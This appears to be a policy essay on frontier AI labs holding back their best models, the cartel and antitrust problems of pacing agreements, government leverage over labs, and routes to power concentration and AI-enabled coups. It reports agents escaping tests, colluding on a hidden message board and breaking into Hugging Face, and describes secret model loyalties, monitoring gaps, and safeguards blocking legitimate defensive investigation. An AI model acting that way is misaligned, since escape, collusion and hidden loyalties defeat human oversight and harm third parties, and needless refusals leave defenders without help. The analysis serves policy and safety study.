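Five patient firms could thus sustain a cartel even if they took two years to respond to cheating, so having five labs instead of three protects the public only weakly. There may also be fewer than five real competitors. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a review of AI in the second quarter of 2026, counts only five companies that had been able to spend enough to develop a cutting-edge model, and considers only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, to be setting the pace.

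The condition assumes that:

- the firms are equal and their products identical;
- a cheat can serve the whole market;
- the others are certain to notice and will punish the cheat forever;
- no outsider can enter the market;
- nobody expects the competition to end at a known date;
- the law imposes no penalties.

Labs depart from these assumptions in ways that make an agreement both easier and harder to sustain. Chips are scarce, so a lab that broke an agreement couldn't immediately serve everyone, which makes cheating less attractive. Chinese open-weight models make a cartel less profitable, because customers could switch to them if American labs stopped improving what they sold. Labs may also see little future profit to protect if they expect the next few generations of models to decide which lab wins. If a lab that cheats gains k periods' worth of the whole industry's profit, the minimum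 discount factor needed to sustain an agreement among n labs rises to 1 − 1/(kn). For five labs and a gain of ten periods' profit, that is 0.98.

Labs could compete fiercely over what they sell while holding back their best models, so the eight models they launched within ten days in November 2026, and Anthropic's price cut, don't show that the public is getting the best ones. Labs might hold them back without any agreement. If each lab separately decides that its best model is more valuable in its own research, the public loses access just as it would under a cartel. US antitrust law punishes agreements in restraint of trade, and similar behaviour alone doesn't prove that an agreement exists.

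European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, Clubic reports, but Daimler paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the cartel. The case shows that competitors can use an agreement about standards to prevent improvement as well as to require it, and that a company will expose its partners if the law makes this profitable.

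### Agreements to withhold and agreements to slow down

A lab would notice within hours if a rival put a new model on sale, but it can't watch the rival's training runs. An agreement to withhold releases therefore seems easier for labs to enforce than one to slow training.

The economics of detection mostly supports this. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler argues that the main threat to a cartel is secret price cutting, which its members have to infer from unexpected losses of customers. He thought public bidding helped cartels because each firm could see what the others had offered. A public release is similarly visible. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), by Edward Green and Robert Porter, models a harder case, in which firms see the market price but not one another's output. A low price can mean that someone cheated or that demand was weak.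 To deter cheating, the firms must respond to very low prices with a period of competition, so price wars break out even when nobody has cheated.

If labs agreed to slow training, they would struggle to tell whether a rival was cheating. A rival whose next model was unexpectedly strong might have broken the pact, or its researchers might have had a good idea. Labs would have to tolerate some cheating or risk returning to a race by mistake. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares such a pact with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. AI training is also hard to detect, because a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

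Hidden models make an agreement to withhold releases even easier to sustain. If all the labs have similar models ready, they can answer a rival's release with their own within days or weeks. Even for firms that discount the future at 50% a year, a response within a month corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.97, well above the 0.80 that five firms need to sustain the agreement. But a lab that secretly trained faster could gain months on its rivals before they noticed, and they couldn't recover that time by reacting quickly.

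However, the inference depends on what the labs have agreed. They could easily enforce a fixed ceiling, such as a maximum benchmark score for released models. They would struggle to enforce a promise to sell only models one generation behind their internal frontier, because nobody outside a lab can see that frontier. A lab could also secretly give its best model to a bank or an army, the equivalent of Stigler's secret price cut.

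With these qualifications, the inference is right, and it is bad news for the public. Labs could probably enforce a ceiling on releases among themselves, while customers couldn't tell whether a better model existed. A pact to slow training might protect the public better, but it would need inspectors inside the labs. Those inspectors would have to be careful about what they passed on, since detailed reports on each lab's plans would also help the labs run a cartel.

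### The calls to slow down

The demand for such a pact became public on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that it had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of Amodei and other leaders. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) stresses their demand for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

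Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do. A promise to slow down is then worthless without punishment for breaking it. The situation is more hopeful if each lab would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, because then it only needs assurance that they will. The New Indian Express cites a formal model that includes both possibilities. The larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for any rational agreement. Hidden models make both situations worse because a lab can't see whether its rivals have kept their word.

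Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, labs would take in embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei wants to give labs and outside evaluators enough time to make each model safe, but he does not want to halt training. He argues that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

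Pachocki's November essay also proposes that labs agree on a level of pretraining progress, measured by log-perplexity and other metrics, that none would exceed until they had better ways to monitor their models' behaviour. Exame notes that the companies have not agreed to this proposal. A common limit on internal models would at least address the right problem, because labs already use those models before release.

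Critics have good reasons for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A company in the lead has more to gain than its challengers from an agreement that preserves everyone's position. Il Foglio complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at his prediction that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's share prospectus is also less definite than Amodei's essay. thezvi quotes the prospectus as stating that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

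Some of the labs' actions also suggest sincerity. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI published figures that its competitors could use. Both also supported calls for rules that would bind them. A company interested only in slowing its rivals would have had little reason to accept these disadvantages first, though none of this proves that an agreement would serve the public.

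American antitrust law makes no general exception for good motives. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal without examining its effects. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a promise to slow AI development could fall into that category. The firm thinks a court would view labs very differently if they researched safety together but each set its own development timetable. But David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition.

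*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Current and former officials of both parties responded sceptically, and several said that labs could already work together on safety under existing law, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The article suggests a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats as a model, but says it probably would not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that some AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies' public promises to "pace the frontier" were already an illegal agreement.

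One way to judge a pacing agreement is by its effect on the gap between internal and public models. If labs advance 2.5 points a month and release models after four months, the gap is 10 points. Halving their speed with the same delay would shrink it to 5 points. If they halved their speed but doubled the delay to allow longer checks after internal use began, the gap would still be 10 points. If they doubled the delay without slowing their research, it would grow to 20. An agreement that limits what labs build and use themselves can therefore make the public safer without making it weaker relative to the labs, while one that limits only what they sell would increase the labs' power, even if it prevented some misuse.

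The labs would also be setting these limits among themselves, so meetings about safety could turn into meetings about release dates or prices. Publishing the terms, admitting smaller labs and restricting what the companies may tell one another would reduce that danger, and government oversight could reduce it further. Forming a cartel would not require these concessions, so the companies' willingness to make them would be some evidence that they were not trying to form one.

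### Collusion among the models

Labs might end up colluding without anyone intending it, even if the people running them wanted to restrain one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms were not instructed to collude and did not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any that undercut the others. The same could happen if labs used similar systems to set prices or plan releases.

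More seriously, advanced models might cooperate against the people who use them. In Cotra's example, misaligned systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might work together to disempower both governments, even if the systems had different goals. She expects developers to train such systems in broadly similar ways, so the same faults could appear in all of them.

Nobody has shown that models from competing labs have conspired with one another. The closest evidence is the Hugging Face attack, in which the escaped agents were running two different OpenAI models and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, according to Holland & Knight. Those agents all came from one company and were taking part in the same test, so their cooperation is only weak evidence that rivals' models would conspire. But labs increasingly use AI to monitor other AI, and a model that was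 cooperating with a rival lab's model might not warn the people at its own lab.

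## Whether governments can offset a capability lag with other kinds of power

A government that has to use public models may be a generation behind the labs in AI and still be far more powerful than any of them. Power is the ability to get other people to do things, or to stop them from doing things, and a more capable model adds to its owner's power only through something else, such as money, weapons or access to other people's computers. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that no company yet earns as much as 1% of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter.

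A lab's home government has several powers over it that don't depend on having a good model.

| Power | How a government could use it against a lab | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Fine the company, prosecute its executives or order it to stop | Needs evidence, and cases take years |
| Force | Arrest people or occupy a data centre | Can't recover a model that someone has already copied |
| Chips | Stop suppliers from selling to the lab | Chips already installed keep working |
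| Electricity | Refuse a grid connection or cut the supply | Some data centres have their own generators |
| Exports | Forbid foreigners to use a model | Leaves the lab's domestic staff free to use it |
| Inspection | Send experts to examine unreleased models | Needs a legal right of entry and competent inspectors |

Most of these powers work no matter how good the lab's model is. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and an official who knows nothing about AI can order the supplier to disconnect it. This could change if labs moved their computing elsewhere. On 25 November 2026 the US communications regulator authorised SpaceX to deploy up to a million satellites for computing in orbit, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026). Solar-powered satellites don't need the grid, but the company would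 still need the government's permission for launches and radio frequencies.

The law limits how a democratic government can use these powers. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Such limits protect companies and citizens, but they also slow the government down in a real emergency.

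A lag in AI still matters, because officials have to know that something is wrong before they can act. The army and the police also depend on software, which a lab with a good enough hidden model might be able to disable. Other kinds of power therefore offset a capability lag only while the government can see what a lab is doing and act before the lab can stop it.

### Decisions about access in 2026

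The US government began intervening directly in the release of models in June 2026. President Trump signed an order asking labs to voluntarily let the government test new models 30 days before release, according to Mail.ru's *CNBC узнал о планах Белого дома регулировать доступ компаний к ИИ-моделям*, a Russian news summary. The Department of Commerce, however, forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", as The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reports. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is probably why the restriction included foreign nationals in the US.

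Anthropic said the department had cited only a vague risk that someone could compromise the models, and had not disclosed any method of bypassing their safeguards that had led to harm. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to express concern. Anthropic complied anyway, and later got permission to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Commerce then lifted the export restrictions on both models.

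OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order. It first offered the model only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. The company called this a short-term step towards a broader release and a repeatable process for future models.

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had gone further and was deciding which companies could use new models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners in Project Glasswing, through which it shared Mythos for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI had chosen those in a similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both lists now required government approval. The change came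 with Gold Eagle, a new government programme that works with private companies to find and repair software vulnerabilities.

The White House disputed this account. An official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that government tests are voluntary, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* (in Romanian). The claim about partner lists rests on anonymous sources, so it is less certain than the events of June, which the companies confirmed. But Commerce had cut off many of Anthropic's users only a few weeks earlier, so a lab that received a "voluntary" request had good reason to agree.

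The government could thus stop two of the strongest labs from selling their best models as they wished, and neither lab refused. It used this power to restrict outsiders' access. None of the reported measures stopped the labs' American staff from using the models, though the order against Anthropic, read literally, would have covered its foreign employees. While the restrictions lasted, they widened the gap between the labs and most of their customers.

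### A voluntary accord

The administration chose a lighter approach to the labs' own conduct. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

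Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Outside auditors check it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors' reports. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so as written it extends to hidden models and goes further than a request for access before release.

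But the accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties, appoints no agency to supervise compliance and does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority receives the reports. So if an auditor found that a lab was misusing a hidden model and told the board committee, the accord would not require the auditor to tell the government. The committee would have to act against the company's own management. Directors sometimes do this, but they usually act late.

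On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) states that the force has 120 days to produce a report on risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027. The force has also begun considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

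The same law firm describes an investigation of several leading AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, which is a much stronger power than anything in the accord. But the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, so it may be hard to extend to a model that no consumer uses. Extending it may be easier if the model harms someone outside the lab, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

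The accord was given deadlines in early December. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. Anyone can now check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but a company that misses one still faces no penalty.

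Congress has not filled the gap with legislation. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that some members were still asking for it in late November, including Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### What governments can see

Officials can learn a lot about what a lab buys. Satellite photographs show its data centres, grid operators know how much electricity they use, and chip makers know how many chips they sold it. But to find out what an unreleased model can do, the government must ask the lab or inspect it.

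The June order gives the government some notice, but the 30 days count back from a model's release. If a lab uses a model internally for four months before release, officials who test it 30 days beforehand see it after staff have used it for three months. If the lab never plans to release the model, the request never applies.

The United States briefly had a broader rule. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report when they were training very large models, along with the results of their safety tests. The duty began with training, so it would have covered models that companies didn't plan to release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

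*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper on American and European rules, gives three reasons a hidden model can escape oversight. The laws are often unclear about whether they cover internal systems. They tend to require an assessment at a single point in time, but a lab may keep changing a model it uses internally. Regulators also depend on companies for information the companies have reasons to withhold.

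The European Union's AI Act has the first of these problems. Its duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. According to the act's preamble, they should not apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that research on its next model meets these conditions, but a regulator could answer that the research is essential to the lab's products. The act's text does not resolve the disagreement.

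California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is clearer. It requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Few other laws give a government this kind of information about hidden models. But the office receives a summary of the company's own findings, and three months is a long time when a developer can have a new internal model every month or two, as Anthropic did between July and October.

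In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research warned that a company automating its own research could accumulate power with hardly anyone outside noticing. It recommended that labs decide in advance who may use internal models and for what, have a board oversee that use, share selected information with government, and work with government on emergency plans. These proposals would help a government that wanted to use the powers it already has, but much less so if it had no experts who could judge the information or if the people running the lab lied to it.

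### Could a company overpower its own government?

Cotra argues that a leading company could become a threat even to the United States. She reasons that just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from software attacks, fraud, propaganda and drones run by AI. This is already happening in software, where AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them unaided. The need for AI is less clear when the attacker is a company with a known address. Just as police can stop a fast car with a roadblock, they can arrest a company's executives without having a better model than theirs.

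The top companies are within a few months of one another, but Cotra argues that the same few months will mean a much larger gap in capability once AI does most AI research. This is true if progress speeds up, but the gap may still not be decisive. Three generations, or about 24 points on Epoch's index, is an arbitrary but reasonable guess at an advantage that others couldn't overcome. For a two-month lead to equal 24 points, labs would have to gain 12 points a month, which is almost ten times the trend since 2024 and nearly five times Anthropic's recent pace as METR estimated it. Nobody has observed progress that fast. Cotra says her argument depends heavily on how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them.

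If a company did get that far ahead, she thinks human institutions and other companies' AI might both be too weak to defend against it. The police and the armed forces would then have to rely on the company's AI. If the company had trained it to serve the chief executive rather than the law, the government would in effect be full of double agents.

A government can reduce this danger by buying AI for critical systems from several companies, as long as their products are about equally good. If one American company's product is clearly better, a general who faces a foreign enemy with excellent AI will not want to use the second-best system just to limit that company's influence, and might well decide that the foreign enemy is the more urgent problem.

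The US Department of War has already clashed with a supplier, Anthropic, over the company's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, see the dispute as a warning of how the risks of concentrated power will appear. The government could object or turn to another supplier because Anthropic set its limits openly, but in the case Cotra describes, the limits would be secret and there would be no other supplier.

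In her other scenario, the company never sells its model. She thinks a company with exclusive use of a vast superintelligent workforce could plausibly develop weapons fast enough to threaten the US military. This is harder to believe as it stands. Even with perfect designs, the company would need time to obtain materials, build a factory and test the weapons, and neighbours and suppliers would notice.

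Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes an easier route. A company with superhuman hacking ability could take over the army's existing autonomous weapons. It might not need many, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. This route requires the army to have deployed enough autonomous weapons, so the government controls part of the risk through what it buys.

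It is also unclear whether the government could shut the company down in time. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He is discussing AI that has escaped human control, which he expects to have advantages in hacking, politics, robotics and new weapons. A company in control of equally strong AI would have the same advantages, along with lawyers, customers and a legitimate reason to run its data centres. It could spend months making itself useful to the government before anyone saw a reason to act against it.

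What Cotra describes could therefore happen if progress is extremely fast and the government notices too late or has made itself dependent. Among other remedies, she proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this and a third party to verify both. One of her readers thinks the government is much more likely to nationalise the companies, wholly or partly, and decide for itself what their models should value. Nationalisation would remove the danger of a company overpowering the state, but it would do so by giving the executive branch the companies' models.

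### Forecasts of extreme concentration

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up about 8 percentage points of this, while routes that involve heads of government make up more than half of the total. The post ranks two routes as the most likely, an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy allying with a leading AI company.

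The estimates assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that people have solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what those controlling it intend. Someone who gives these two conditions together a 50% chance would put the risk from such futures at about 11.5%, and would have to add any risk from futures where either condition fails. The conditions also exclude a takeover by AI itself, so Christiano's estimate is about a different danger. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Patel says Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development.

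The figures come from the author's gut estimates and a simple model that takes more detailed gut estimates as inputs, so they can't settle whether the risk is 8% or 3%. The ranking of the routes is more useful because it rests on a reason that others can examine. The post argues that a company's own government is an obstacle, because officials would notice the company's growing power and could end it.

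The evidence of 2026 supports the second half of that reason better than the first. Anthropic complied when Commerce told it to cut off foreign users, but that order concerned a model the company was selling. A company that hides its strongest model can grow more powerful without its products showing it, and US law gives federal officials little right to inspect the company. The 8% would probably have to be higher if labs kept several generations of models to themselves and the government relied on what they chose to report.

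The history of the British East India Company also gives the argument some support. The company minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column, Mukunda uses it as a precedent for AI companies that compete with states for power. The company never overthrew the government in London, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857, Britain nationalised it and took over its lands and army.

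That was more than 90 years after the company gained the right to tax Bengal, and its political influence accounted for part of the delay. In the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or received payments from it. AI companies spend on politics as well. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent over $29 million on a single Democratic primary in New York, where different companies and executives backed different candidates. Their rivalry may have limited what any of them gained from the spending.

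A company could also weaken the government's will to act without confronting it directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen through many small steps. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement, which makes them richer still. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Nobody in this account has to plan a takeover, and at each step the government may believe it is protecting the economy.

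An alliance between a head of government and a company ranks as the larger danger because each supplies what the other lacks. The company has the best models, while the head of government has the police, the army, the regulators and a claim to legitimacy. The head of government can call off the investigation that would have stopped the company, and the company can offer ways to watch opponents, win elections or replace officials who refuse illegal orders. The alliance removes the obstacle that keeps the company's own routes down to 8%. The remaining obstacles are the courts, the legislature, the voters, rival companies and officials who refuse to cooperate.

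Nothing that happened in 2026 amounts to such an alliance, but some critics worried that events were moving toward one. After the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, complained in The National of a future in which "the few control an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology". David Rothkopf, a former Clinton administration official, questioned whether the government could independently oversee companies whose executives are close to the president. His examples included the approval of SpaceX's satellites, though IBTimes UK notes that the decision doesn't by itself prove favouritism.

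The quarrel between Anthropic and the Department of War is evidence on the other side. A company can check the government's power by refusing to build something for the army, as long as the government can't force it to or turn to a more willing rival. Competition among several equally strong labs makes it harder for any one of them to dominate the state, but it also means a head of state can usually find a lab willing to help.

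### When access narrows to a few people

Labs and governments are both large groups of people, and AI could shrink them. Forethought treats exclusive access to AI capabilities as a danger both between projects and within them. Once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project can pull ahead of its rivals. Within a project, a chief executive or a senior official can keep the newest capabilities from everyone else, including colleagues.

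A lab could have respectable reasons to limit how many employees can use its model. Having fewer users would reduce the chances of theft and free computing power for the most important project. A chief executive could persuade a board that cared about safety with either argument. In the extreme case, one person would have access to millions of superintelligent systems.

The three authors calculate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a project in 2030 could run 1 to 10 billion human-equivalent copies. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. These figures depend entirely on the efficiency assumption, but even a thousandth of the lower figure would be 5 million workers, far more than any lab employs.

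A lab's staff now limit what its leaders can do, because they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, as more than two dozen sources did with Mills. An AI workforce might do none of these things. In one of the report's scenarios, a lab replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but management argues that these would reduce productivity. The system will then help with plans that are wrong but not yet illegal, such as giving the next generation of models a secret loyalty to the chief executive. Those models can pass the loyalty on to their successors, until a version of it reaches the armed forces without any human engineer knowing.

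Researchers have built models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, but only as demonstrations. There is no public evidence that a lab has made a model secretly loyal to the lab's leaders. Access seems fairly wide for now, at least at Anthropic, where most employees can use new internal models. If a lab started limiting its best model to a handful of people, that would be a warning sign, but outsiders would be unlikely to see it.

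The same thing can happen on the government's side. In the report's military scenario, officials under pressure from a foreign rival buy robots to replace soldiers and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. Today a president who wants to use the army against the country needs thousands of people to cooperate. Hadshar, in an interview with Qureshi, adds that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, where a court is quick if it hears an urgent case in three weeks. Hadshar says they may not carry over to AI workforces that act much faster.

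This limits how much protection several equal labs can give. According to the coup report, the risk would probably be significantly higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several similarly capable ones, since an executive or official could misuse any of them. The report recommends sharing capabilities with several independent parties, building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive branch, and protecting models even against a lab's own senior managers. It also recommends a rule that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards, but argues that others are beyond one person's reach, and that a leader who never gets a clear opportunity may never think of seizing power.

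### Governments without a leading lab

Most governments have neither the best models nor legal authority over the companies that build them. The June order against Anthropic did not exempt citizens of allied countries, whose governments had no vote on it. When The National asked whether such measures contradicted Pax Silica, an American effort to strengthen coalitions on AI, the State Department replied that technological dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". An ally that had built Fable 5 into its hospitals would have learned that its access depended on a US official as well as on Anthropic.

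The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sat with the leaders of the largest Western economies at the 2026 G7 summit in the French Alps. Mint's *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream* takes this as a sign that even powerful states are courting the labs. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a report that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI companies for security. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI formed a partnership with NATO in November. Such deals may give allies better models than they could build themselves, but also increase what they would lose if the company or the US government changed its mind.

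China is the main exception. Its best labs are only months behind the American ones, and its government has the authority to inspect them, direct their research or take their models for its own use. An American lab that wanted to dominate China would face a state with nuclear weapons as well as its own AI.

Other countries have narrower kinds of leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to the chip manufacturer TSMC. Either government could slow every lab in the world by stopping exports. Doing so would badly damage its own economy, and Taiwan would also risk the American support its defence depends on. This leverage is therefore better suited to preventing an extreme abuse than to winning a dispute over access. Chips already in data centres would also keep running.

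The European Union controls access to a large market and can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. This gives it leverage over companies that sell in Europe, but less over models that a company never sells anywhere. Labs could also respond to strict rules by releasing models in Europe later, which would widen the gap for Europeans. Many poorer countries lack even this leverage. Görgen describes the governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines while the American government endorses the labs' self-regulation.

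For these states, the home government's power over its labs is only partly reassuring. The East India Company eventually had to submit to London, but only after it had ruled much of India for about a century. During the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, it raised taxes while at least a million people died. A US government that kept firm control of its labs might protect Americans from them but still use their hidden models against other countries, or let the labs do so. The coup report warns that whoever seized power in the country with the most advanced AI might eventually control the rest of the world.

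Smaller states can protect themselves a little by using more than one supplier, asking for guaranteed notice before a cut-off, or buying computing power together. They can also keep copies of open-weight models, and most of the best of these come from China. Nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own computers, but such a model is probably more than a generation behind the best ones inside the labs.

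## What defenders and the public can do from one generation behind

Keeping a copy of an open-weight model protects a hospital or a small state only if the model is good enough to help it find and repair its weaknesses before a stronger system exploits them. For AI-enabled defence to be a counterweight to the labs, defenders must also be able to do this without the permission of the stronger system's owner, who could otherwise withdraw it and leave them exposed.

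### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had to defend itself against a lab's hidden model. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack a real company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

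| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up a shared message board |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later traces to the agents |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 13 July | Last action that Hugging Face traces |
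| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads the company to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had used accounts on four other outside services. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

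Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a language model it uses to sort security alerts. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

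OpenAI had the better models but wasn't monitoring them closely enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

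The defenders had to investigate with an older model. Hugging Face first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This open-weight model performs roughly as well on benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and it still helped reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 actions by the intruders.

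Hugging Face told the public within three days of the last of these actions, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Detailed reports followed more than six weeks after the break-in. The disclosure was fairly quick, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police, so OpenAI would have had difficulty staying silent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that AI companies face very light federal regulation and decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour by their models.

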